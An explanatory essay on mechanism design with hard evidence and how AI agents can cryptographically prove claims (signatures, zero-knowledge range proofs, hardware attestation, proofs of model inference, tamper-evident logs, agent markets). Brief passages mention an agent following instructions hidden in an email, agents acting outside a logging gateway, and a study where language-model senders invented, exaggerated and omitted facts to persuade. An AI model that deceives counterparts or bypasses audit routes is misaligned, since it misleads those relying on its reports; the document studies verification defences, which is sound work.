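In this formula, *u_i(a)* is the position of outcome *a* on a scale that agent *i* wants to move up or down, depending on his type *t_i*, and *v_i(t_i)* is how much the planner gains for each step up that scale. For example, some employees may want a task and others may want to avoid it, while the manager cares about how well each would do it.

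Under these conditions, Ben-Porath and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that one of the planner's best mechanisms uses no lotteries and makes honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others report. They also prove that if she makes no promises and does what seems best after seeing the evidence, there is an equilibrium with the same outcomes.

### Why a promise gains nothing

We can check this with the violins. Suppose a planner who can commit sets prices to minimize the average squared difference between price and quality. As before, half the certificates are missing.

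Sellers without certificates can all say the same things, and they all want the highest price, so the buyer has to pay them the same price *p*. A seller with a certificate can hide it, so he must also get at least *p*. Her best plan is to pay him the quality he proves or *p*, whichever is higher. She still has to choose *p*.

| Price without a certificate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.25 |
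| 4.64 | 5.66 |
| 5.5 | 6.19 |

The best *p* is the average quality of the violins for which she pays it. That is 4.64, the same price buyers paid without commitment.

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the general result in a similar way. The planner would like to pay more for the better violins in the silent group, but their sellers can't prove what they have. She could persuade sellers of the worse violins to show their certificates only by paying them at least as much as they get when they hide the certificates, but she wanted the information in order to pay them less.

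The same reasoning applies to the judge and the baby. If mild and severe injuries are equally likely and the judge wants to minimize the average squared error, the best she can do is award $10,000 every time, whether or not she can commit.

With several agents, Ben-Porath and colleagues reduce the problem to separate games. In each game, one agent tries to influence the planner's estimate of *v_i*, and the planner tries to make that estimate accurate. Their example is a dean who has one job to give to a department. Suppose that Physics and History both want the job, and each has a candidate whose value to the dean is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Physics lacks proof half the time and History one time in ten, so when a department shows no proof, the dean estimates its candidate's value at 4.64 for Physics and 2.93 for History.

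She therefore gives Physics the job unless History proves a value of 5 or more. If History does, the job goes to the department that proves the higher value. She would make the same choices without committing to them. Physics benefits from its poor record-keeping, because she can infer less about its candidate when it proves nothing.

The dean has two agents, but neither knows anything about the other's candidate, so neither can take the plaintiff's role in the challenge mechanism. If their information were related, she could use one department's report to check the other's, and each department's best strategy would depend on what it believed about the other.

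### When commitment does matter

Outside these conditions, a promise can be valuable. For example, once the judge who offered to buy the scan has seen it, she knows the right award and would rather save the public's money than pay the refund. A defendant who expects this will hide the scan. The judge's payoff doesn't fit the formula because the severity of the injury determines what she wants the baby to receive, while the refund changes only what the defendant pays.

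Commitment may also matter if the planner can learn an agent's type by paying for an inspection. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that some such problems have the same solution as a suitably adjusted problem with missing certificates, but warn that the result about commitment need not carry over. If the threat of inspection makes everyone honest, the planner would rather not pay to inspect anyone, and agents who expect this have no reason to be honest.

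Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) were the first to show that a planner facing an agent with evidence may not need commitment. They assumed one agent, whose types all wanted the same thing, and a planner with only two options, such as accepting or rejecting a request. They did not assume that the agent could present all his evidence together.

Hart, Kremer and Perry's *Evidence Games* (2017) allowed more than two options but assumed that the agent could present all his evidence. It also assumed that as the planner makes the agent better off, her expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls, whatever she believes about him. The violin buyers meet this condition because their error grows as the price moves away from the average quality in either direction. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman extended the result to several agents and to types with opposite preferences.

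### An equilibrium in which nobody listens

The theorems about commitment guarantee that a good equilibrium exists, but there may be others. Suppose a city with one resident is deciding whether to build a hospital. After taxes, the hospital is worth either 3 or −1 to him, with equal probability. He has no evidence, and the city wants what is best for him.

In one equilibrium, he says truthfully whether he wants the hospital and the city does as he asks, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. In another, the city ignores him and always builds, because the hospital is worth 1 on average. Since his answer has no effect, he may as well give the same one whether or not he wants the hospital, and the city then has no reason to listen because his answer tells it nothing.

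If the city could commit to following his request, it would eliminate the second equilibrium. Commitment does not improve the best equilibrium here, but the city needs it for full implementation. Ben-Porath and colleagues find the same kind of multiplicity in the separate game for an agent whose evidence may be missing, whenever talk can help the planner distinguish types with opposite preferences. Hart, Kremer and Perry proposed a criterion that selects the planner's best equilibrium when there are several.

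### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

Planners usually commit by announcing their rules publicly, so that everyone can see if they break them. But the rules may reveal something the planner wants to keep secret. For instance, a buyer who knows how a seller calculates her price may be able to work out the seller's costs.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023; earlier titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*) describes how Goethe tried to solve this problem when he sold a publisher the right to print one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher knew the lowest offer Goethe would accept. Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else.

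In their simplest example, a seller fixes a secret price and a buyer says how much the item is worth to him. They trade at the secret price if it is no higher than the value he states. Suppose the price is 6, and both the price and the stated value must be below 8. In binary the price is 110, and the seller commits to each digit separately.

She uses two large public numbers, *g* and *h*, chosen at random from a set in which powers are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. For a digit of 0 she publishes *g* raised to a secret random power, and for a digit of 1 she publishes *h* raised to a secret random power. The results look equally random, so the buyer can't tell whether a published number represents 0 or 1. She can't change a digit later, because she would have to find the power that turns *g* into *h*, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

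If the buyer says the item is worth 7 to him, she reveals the price and the secret powers, and he checks them. If he says 4, she has to prove that the price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. She can do this by proving that the first digit of the price is 1 and that at least one of the other two digits is 1. A standard procedure lets her show that she knows a secret power of *h* for one of those two digits without revealing which. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

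Canetti and colleagues prove that a planner can do this for any mechanism in which honesty is always an agent's best choice and taking part never leaves him worse off. The planner first proves that her hidden rules have these properties, then hears the agents' reports, and then proves that the outcome follows from the rules. The guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems being hard and on nobody having enormous computing power, and there is a tiny chance they fail. A quantum computer could break the method in the price example, but cryptographers have alternatives designed to resist one.

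The proof exposes a planner who breaks her rules but doesn't stop her from breaking them, so a judge who would suffer nothing for going back on her word still can't commit. Hiding the rules also works best when agents don't need to know them to decide what to do. The buyer can safely state his true value whatever the secret price is, but the plaintiff in the scan case has to know the fines to decide whether to challenge the defendant.

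## What can an AI agent prove to another party?

The seller with the secret price used cryptography to prove something about her rules. AI agents, programs built on language models that act for people or companies, can use similar methods to prove things to one another.

Everything an AI agent sends is a string of digits, so it can't present a physical X-ray or photograph. A string works as hard evidence only if an agent would be practically unable to produce it if the claim were false. As before, an item proves only that the true state is one in which the agent could have presented it. With cryptographic evidence, this is often not what the recipient wants to know. A valid signature under the sentence "this order is within the limit" proves only that someone with the right key signed the sentence, not that the sentence is true.

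In 2020, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Their recommendations included third-party audits, better records of how developers build and run AI systems, and secure hardware. They noted that secure hardware existed for ordinary processors but not for the specialized chips that AI increasingly ran on. Chip makers have since begun to sell AI chips with secure hardware, and researchers can now prove that a model with tens of billions of parameters produced a particular answer.

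### Whose key signed this?

A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, illustrates the mathematics with tiny numbers. An agent's private key is 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when we divide 2⁷ by 23. To prove that it knows the private key, the agent exchanges three messages with the other party:

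1. The agent picks a random number, here 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The other party sends back a random challenge, here 5.
3. The agent computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, subtracts multiples of 11 and sends 5. (It can do this because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)

The other party then checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 9.

If the challenge had been 6, the answer would have been 1. Anyone who could give both answers could subtract one from the other and get −4, which equals 7, the key, when we count in elevens. So someone who doesn't know the key can prepare for at most one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible. To sign a message, the agent derives the challenge from a hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the message.

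A credential is a statement about the agent that someone else has signed. For example, a bank might sign a statement that whoever holds a certain key may trade for a certain client. The recipient has to trust that the bank checked this and that the agent's owner protected the key. Credentials are quick to check, often taking less than a millisecond. But they identify a key, not a program, so the owner can give the key to a different program. The right program can also go wrong, for instance by following instructions hidden in an email it reads.

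### A number below a limit

In Gopalakrishna's case study, a trading agent wants to place an order worth $7.35 million for a client. A risk agent must check that the order is no larger than $10 million, but doesn't need to know the amount. Today the trading agent would usually either reveal the amount or claim to have checked it, which is cheap talk.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both. The trading agent first commits to the amount *v* by publishing

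*C* = *vG* + *rH*,

where *r* is a secret random number, and *G* and *H* are public mathematical objects that anyone can add or multiply but nobody can feasibly divide. The random term hides *v*, and the agent can't later claim that *C* contains a different amount. The risk agent can subtract *C* from 10 million times *G* to get a commitment to the difference between the limit and the order, still without learning either the order or the difference.

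The trading agent then proves that the order and the difference both lie between 0 and 2³². In cents, they are 735 million and 265 million. If the order were for $12.5 million, the difference would be negative. In this arithmetic a negative number counts as a number more than 70 digits long, so the proof would fail. (If the agents count in cents, the risk agent multiplies *G* by a billion instead of 10 million.)

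On one virtual processor core, Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to produce a proof and 1.0 milliseconds to check it. The proof was 608 bytes. These figures are for a single range check, and the order needs two, so the total times and size may be up to twice as large. A method that is easier to inspect, which proves each binary digit separately, took about three-quarters of a second to produce a proof and about the same to check it.

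A program called a gateway issues a fresh random number for each request, and a proof works only for that number, that order and that version of the rule. The company's compliance staff sign the limit, because an agent that could register its own limit could set it high enough for any order to pass. Gopalakrishna tried altering proofs, reusing old ones and registering unsigned limits, and the gateway rejected every attempt. His 2,000 random attempts at forgery also failed, but he treats this as a test of the program, because the security rests on the underlying mathematics.

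### Permission for one request

A credential may let an agent trade without settling whether it may place a particular order. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose a single proof that the agent knows the secret behind its public identity, that the request matches a published hash, that the circumstances match another hash, and that the request satisfies the policy. Each part rules out a different misuse. Without the check against the request's hash, for example, an agent could get permission for a harmless request and use it for a different one.

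Their prototype covers only some of this.

| What the proof should guarantee | What the prototype does |
|---|---|
| It works for only one agent | Implemented |
| It works for only one request | Implemented for a whole plan, not for each action and resource |
| Private details stay hidden | Implemented |
| Nobody can use it twice | Implemented in the gateway, outside the proof |
| It works for only one version of the policy | Partly implemented |
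| It works only in the stated circumstances | Not implemented |
| The agent does what it got permission to do | Not implemented |

In a test with a single small policy on an eight-core desktop computer, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309. Both times include starting the software. The proof was 805 bytes. Nobody outside the project has audited the code. The method requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates the system's public parameters and has to destroy the secret numbers used to make them, because anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

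The last row of the table describes a limit of any such proof that better code wouldn't remove. The agent proves that a request is allowed before it acts, so it may then do something else, or the circumstances may change in the meantime. Even if the agent does what it asked to do, the policy in the software may not be the one the company intended. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that a recipient needs separate evidence of what the agent did, for example from secure hardware.

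### What is the machine running?

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the surrounding software never has. When the environment starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote party can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any data.

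An attestation proves that genuine hardware loaded software with a particular hash. The recipient has to trust that the manufacturers designed the chips properly and protected their keys, because a failure in either could let someone produce a false attestation. The recipient also needs to know what the software does, since the hash doesn't reveal this.

Protection for GPUs is recent and has improved quickly. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or the links between GPUs, but the next generation encrypts both. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 GPU, in which adding the attestation software didn't slow the model down but running the GPU in its protected mode did. The slowdown was smaller with longer inputs and more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on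 NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found data transfer between the processor and the GPU to be an important source of the delay.

The measurement describes the software at launch. It doesn't show what data the software reads afterwards, and it covers the model only if the measured software checks which model it loads.

### A valid proof about false data

Suppose the client's order is for $12.5 million, but the trading agent commits to $7.35 million. The proof is still valid, because it concerns only the committed number, and nothing connects that number to the order. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources needed to produce proofs. An agent that can choose the number can produce the proof whatever the size of the order, so the proof refutes no state and is no better than cheap talk as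 evidence about the order.

The simplest remedy is to run the proving program next to the database that holds the orders, where the trading agent can't interfere, and have the database sign the commitment. Alternatively, the database can sign the amount and give it to the agent. In both cases the recipient has to trust whoever runs the database.

Gopalakrishna combines the proof with a hardware attestation so that the recipient can also check which program read the amount. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the order and the gateway's random number, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation. The check fails if anyone replaces either one, so an agent can't attach a genuine attestation from one request to a proof about a different number. The compliance staff can also sign the hash of the only program allowed to make the proof.

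Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock attestation authority whose signing key anyone can work out. The test shows that the programs carry out the checks in the right order, but the mock authority provides no security. Real hardware would add several kilobytes to each message, and the staff would have to approve a new hash every time someone rebuilt the program.

Hardware doesn't fully close the gap, because a sealed-off program may receive its data through the surrounding machine, which could supply a false amount. Gopalakrishna proposes that the program open an encrypted connection to the database from inside the sealed environment, with the database's identity built into the measured software. The machine can then delay the data but not change it. He has specified this connection but not measured it. Even then, if a clerk enters the wrong amount into the database, the result is a valid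 proof of a false statement.

In a market for documents, a seller can also prove which document it is delivering without proving that the contents are true. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) describes a scheme in which a buyer's agent scores an encrypted document without reading it and obtains the document's hash. The seller encrypts the document again with a new key and proves that this key will open a document with the same hash. The buyer locks the payment in a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the seller can collect it only by revealing the key. The buyer therefore gets the document it scored, provided the parties don't collude.

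### Did this model produce this answer?

A company may advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. It can rule this out by committing to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and then proving that those weights produced a given answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two other components of such proofs. Lookup arguments show that the model used the correct values from tables for functions that are awkward to calculate. The sumcheck protocol verifies matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums.

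Sumcheck lets someone verify a sum without adding it up. Suppose *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y*, and the company claims that the values of *f* add up to 10 over the four points where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The company adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 4 + 2*x*. The client checks that this gives 4 and 6 for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which add up to 10.
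2. The client picks a random value for *x*, say 5, where the company's formula gives 14. The company sends *f*(5, *y*) = 8 − 2*y*. The client checks that this gives 8 and 6 for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which add up to 14.
3. The client picks a random value for *y*, say 3, where the new formula gives 2, and checks directly that *f*(5, 3) = 2.

If the company claimed the sum was 11, it would have to send a different formula in step 1, such as 5 + *x*. Two different straight lines meet at most once, in this case at *x* = 1. For any other *x*, the company would have to defend another false number in step 2, and the direct check in step 3 would almost certainly expose it. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the company supplies the value for the final check by opening its commitment.

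In 2025 this looked impractical for long answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. It also cites an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), assuming a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once, which saves a lot of time because much of the work doesn't grow with the sequence's length. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for small GPT-2 models took only about 1.8 times as long when the input grew from 4 to 32 tokens.

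*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds, and compares it with FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic. The next table also includes zkLLM, the 2024 system that took the 803 seconds cited earlier. The times per token are the published proving times divided by the published token counts.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Proof size | Hides the weights |
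|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 0.39 | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.009 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. Sable checks every token the model generates, including any random choices. But its proofs reveal a little about the model's weights, and after about 20,000 proofs an outsider could work out the weights of a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

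Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Gopalakrishna left such proofs out of his system because he thought one would take 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proofs now take a minute and a half, which is still too long for most exchanges between agents.

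Anyone relying on these proofs has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the company or a chip maker. The proofs show only that the committed weights give this output for this input. The output could still be wrong, and the agent might not act on it. The weights also may not exactly match the advertised model. Sable works with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and on one standard text that version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time.

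Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the company running the model commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The client picks one output number at random and checks it against the numbers that feed into it, then does the same for one of those numbers, again chosen at random, and so on back to the input. This takes the company milliseconds. The test caught substitute models that behaved very differently from the promised one. Some natural ways of faking the numbers failed, but a cleverer fake might succeed.

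Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version that resembles a challenge mechanism, with two companies, at least one of which is honest. If the companies give different answers, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where their calculations differ, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The client then needs to check only that step.

### Records of training and conduct

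A developer may also want to prove how it trained a model, which takes much more computation because training repeats a larger calculation many times. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of light retraining for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for full training of an image model with only 10 million parameters.

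Liang and colleagues therefore prove the result of training instead of the process. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses test questions, so it can't adjust the model to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model did. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with 512 tokens on one A100 GPU. They got these estimates by timing separate parts of the calculation on made-up numbers and adding the times, not by timing complete proofs. The auditor learns the score but not what data the developer used. Showing that customers get the same model requires separate proofs of its answers.

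For an agent's conduct, the usual evidence is a log. Gopalakrishna's gateway stores with each entry a hash of that entry and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = hash(*hᵢ₋₁*, *entryᵢ*).

Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the edit. If nobody kept a copy, whoever runs the log could recalculate the whole chain and hide the change. The log is also not proof that every action was recorded, because an agent that acts without going through the gateway leaves no entry.

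### Copies, deletions and promises

The missing entry illustrates the difficulty of proving a negative. Gopalakrishna's system protects the order limit only if the gateway is the sole route to the market. He blocked the other connections to the proving program and confirmed that they failed, but such a test covers only the routes someone thinks to test.

A developer can't prove that no other copy of a model exists, for the same reason that the owner of ten units of a good can't prove he has no more at home. Any proof or attestation about the copy on one machine could be produced even if another copy existed elsewhere.

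Deleting data raises the same problem. A developer can show an empty disk, but the disk would look the same if there were a backup. Secure hardware can help rule out a backup, but only if the data have never left the sealed environment in readable form. The recipient can then check that the measured software erases the data and has no instruction to send them anywhere.

No current evidence can prove that an AI system will behave well in the future. A proof of a test score covers only the auditor's questions, and an attestation covers only the software at launch. The system may later meet unfamiliar inputs, or its owner may replace it. However, an agent can sometimes prove that it has given up an option. In the document market, the buyer's payment stays locked until the seller reveals the key or the deadline passes. The seller can check this on the public ledger without predicting what the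 buyer will want to do.

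## Would attestations remove bad equilibria among AI agents?

AI agents have begun to hire other agents that they didn't build and can't inspect. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that needs a summary of a contract's indemnification clauses. It searches a public directory and finds an agent that advertises this skill but runs on a smaller, cheaper model and confuses which party indemnifies which. An agent's claims about its own quality are cheap talk. Testing the agent is expensive, and its provider can switch to a worse model the following week without changing the advertisement. Buyers therefore can't tell a provider that spends money on reliability from one that overclaims, so the reliable provider earns no more and eventually loses out.

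### Proposals to replace talk with proof

*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buyers' agents pay sellers tiny sums for verified facts about a product. For a used car, the facts might reveal unpaid finance or a past write-off, either of which would end the purchase. An expensive report wouldn't be worth buying for a spare part that costs £15 to £35.

A proof helps only if it covers what the two sides disagree about, as Xie (2026) shows in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*. Suppose a seller's agent has to leave the buyer 20 per cent of what it thinks the product is worth to him, and the buyer's agent insists on 20 per cent of its own estimate. If the seller's agent estimates $100 and the buyer's agent estimates $90, the first asks for $80 and the second will pay at most $72. Proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule would not help, but proof of the data behind its estimate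 might, because the buyer's agent would accept $80 if those data raised its own estimate to $100.

In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) assessed 12 systems and standards for markets in which AI agents hire and pay one another. None fully guarantees that a receipt for finished work means the work meets the agreed terms. Seven guarantee this only in part or under extra assumptions, such as a trustworthy evaluator, and five don't guarantee it at all.

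These proposals concern whether an agent can back up a claim, and few address whether the honest outcome is the only equilibrium. Sun and colleagues list 17 kinds of property that an agent market may need. The list includes making truth-telling an agent's best choice, but not ruling out bad equilibria. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026) develops a general theory of contracts with AI agents whose claims the other side can partly verify. The theory rests on a revelation principle, so it leaves open whether bad equilibria exist alongside the honest one. No theorem so far seems to show that attestations leave AI agents with only good equilibria.

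### One order with many equilibria

Suppose a buyer's agent orders 1,000 answers from a particular model for $10. The answers are worth $15 to the buyer if the agreed model writes them and $3 if a cheap substitute does. The agreed model costs the seller $6 to run and the substitute costs $1. The seller's agent claims to have used the agreed model, and can prove the claim if it is true.

Proving all 1,000 answers would cost too much. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so if cost rises with computing time, a full proof would cost about $270. Proving seven answers, picked at random after delivery, would cost about $2. Any such sample exposes a seller that used the substitute for everything. (A seller that used it for only a tenth of the answers would escape 48 per cent of the time.)

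DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, asked how well computer agents could cooperate if they could prove private information and make binding conditional promises. In their model, each player submits a device, such as a program, that acts for the player. The device can choose who learns its owner's private information, and what action to take, based on the other players' devices. It must disclose that information truthfully or not at all.

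Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 2 has a strong army, but country 1 thinks this unlikely and offers too little, so they go to war. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack. Country 2 can solve this problem with a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's device will accept a suitable division of the territory and leave the weak point alone.

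DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, which describes all the payoffs that a game's equilibria can produce. In their theorem, some combination of actions must produce the payoffs, and each player, whatever he privately knows, must get at least what he could secure if the others united to punish him and withheld their own information from him.

The proof uses devices that recognize one another. If every player submits the expected device, the devices share their owners' information and carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the other devices withhold their owners' information from that player and punish him, so he can't gain by switching. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that achieve almost the same result by simulating one another. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which stops the simulations from going on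 forever.

In the order for 1,000 answers, any price from $6 to $15 can arise in equilibrium. The devices can also fail to trade in equilibrium, because if either device rejects every offer, nothing the other does makes a difference.

If a planner wants a price of $10, the theorem shows that some pair of devices would produce it, which is partial implementation. For full implementation, she would need rules under which the other prices, and no trade, are no longer equilibria. But this model has no planner, and the players choose their own devices. Letting players prove their claims even adds equilibria, because it removes a restriction on the agreed outcome. In an earlier folk theorem by Françoise Forges, where players couldn't disclose anything verifiably, that outcome also had to give nobody a reason to lie about his private information.

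DiGiovanni and Clifton cite none of the work on full implementation, but they recognize the problem. They warn that, to avoid failures of cooperation, agents will have to coordinate on one of several efficient outcomes or be flexible about which they accept.

### When proof alone is enough

Proof can produce a single outcome without special rules, as it did with the violins, but every violin seller wanted to look good. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who would rather not reveal everything. For example, a seller that proved its exact costs might have to sell at cost. For such senders, under some further conditions, voluntary disclosure supports virtually the same payoffs as the sender could get by choosing in advance what the receiver would learn. Some of these equilibria leave the sender worse off than if it had no evidence.

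Sellers in real markets often don't disclose everything, even when they want to look good. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can publish their best benchmark results and say little about safety risks or other limitations. It also cites research on other markets in which mandatory disclosure and outside verification solved only part of the problem.

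Agents may also have to prepare for proofs before they meet. Suppose the seller chooses whether to offer proven answers for $10 or plain answers from the substitute for $2. The buyer chooses which kind to shop for, and checking a proof costs $1. If they choose differently, they don't trade. The table gives the seller's gain first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer wants proven answers | Buyer wants plain answers |
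|---|---|---|
| Seller offers proven answers | $2, $4 | 0, 0 |
| Seller offers plain answers | 0, 0 | $1, $1 |

Trade with proofs and trade without them are both equilibria. Even though the proofs are perfect, no seller gains by offering them if no buyer asks, and no buyer gains by asking if no seller offers them. If the seller could announce its choice first, it would offer proven answers and the buyer would ask for them, but fixing who moves first is already part of designing a mechanism.

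A mechanism can also leave a bad equilibrium in place. In *Market tallies* (2026), traders report their types, and in one version everyone knows how many traders of each type there are. The mechanism cancels all trade if the reports don't match those numbers. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But if several traders misreport and none of them can correct the totals alone, that is also an equilibrium, and nobody trades. *Market tallies* distinguishes between the two standards and concludes that this mechanism doesn't achieve full implementation.

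### What language models do when they can prove things

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested language models both when they could only talk and when they could also disclose verifiable facts. One model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another model, the receiver. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts. Half of them are checkable, but the receiver can make only two to eight checks. If a conclusive check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its entire persuasion reward for that round.

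Five models played both sender and receiver, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each size. Some lied despite the penalty. Kimi K2 Thinking did well with 12 facts by inventing and exaggerating, but worse with 24, where receivers caught more of its lies. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims as a sender but was easily fooled as a receiver. It averaged −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, while GPT-5-mini averaged 0.56.

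Mahmud and colleagues then took one pairing, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, and changed how much the receiver could verify.

| Rules | The sender | The receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Talk only, with no checks | Invents and exaggerates much more | Lowest |
| Some facts checkable, at a cost | Mixes true and false claims with omissions | Between the two |
| The receiver sees the truth about any fact the sender mentions | Rarely invents anything, but leaves out unfavourable facts | Highest |

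So verifiable disclosure reduced lying in this pairing, but the sender could still mislead by omission. The experiment didn't test full implementation, but it did produce some evidence about stability. With 12 facts, there was one pairing in which neither side would have gained by switching to another of the five models. With 24 facts, there was no such pairing, and the best choice of model cycled.

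In two other experiments, language models played experts and customers in a market similar to car repair, where the customer can't tell which treatment he needs. Both tested a verifiability rule, under which an expert couldn't provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), no customer approached an expert under this rule. Most experts set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, but customers also avoided experts whose prices removed that incentive.

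In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers entered the market and pushed prices down. When the experts were self-interested, the group earned 12 per round, half the 24 that standard theory predicts. When the agents had no stated goal, the market was only 9 per cent efficient. Customers could verify what the expert had done but not whether it was needed. Attestations have a similar limit, since proof that a model ran doesn't show that its answers are right.

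### A bond and a challenge

The seller in the example could prove a sample of its answers with every order. The buyer would pay only if the proof was valid, so the seller would earn $2 by using the agreed model and lose $1 by using the substitute. Like the pianist, the seller wants to show what it has, so no challenger is needed. Proof costs $2 per order under this rule, which a challenge mechanism would save.

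Suppose the seller deposits a $10 bond with an escrow program, which holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules. The buyer can accept the answers or pay $2 to challenge them. If the seller then proves the sample, it gets the price, its bond and the buyer's $2. If it doesn't, the buyer gets back the price and the $2, plus $8 of the bond, and the escrow keeps the rest of the bond. The table again gives the seller's gain first.

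| | Buyer accepts | Buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used the agreed model | $4, $5 | $4, $3 |
| Seller used the substitute | $9, −$7 | −$11, $11 |

If the buyer knows which model wrote the answers, it accepts in the first row and challenges in the second. The seller expects this and uses the agreed model. That is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the attestation and the rules together remove the bad outcome here.

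The result requires the planner's goal to be measurable, which it is here because the seller has a proof in one state and not in the other. It also depends on the cost of proof. A challenged seller who presents a proof gains $22, made up of the price, the bond and the buyer's $2. A genuine proof must therefore cost less than $22 and a forged one must cost more, which is the same condition on the reward as in the scan case. If a forgery cost $15, a dishonest seller would forge the proof when challenged, the buyer would stop challenging, and the seller would use the substitute.

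Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism can work with a much smaller reward, but even a small reward may encourage forgery when the evidence is digital. Extracting the signing key from a chip might be very expensive, but anyone who has the key can produce false attestations at almost no cost. In that case, no reward is small enough to make forgery unprofitable.

The seller also has to be able to pay. Posting the bond in advance prevents the seller from disappearing when it owes a fine, but ties up money. A seller with 10,000 open orders would need $100,000 in escrow. If the buyer is informed, the bond is hardly necessary, because a refund alone would leave a dishonest seller with a $1 loss.

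Finally, the rules need an enforcer. A program on a public ledger can't depart from its rules as a judge can, but it enforces only what its code checks. Sun and colleagues tested ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, with four document tasks and three ways of approving the work.

| Who approves payment | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
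| An evaluator that must follow an automatic check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same check, which the seller can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

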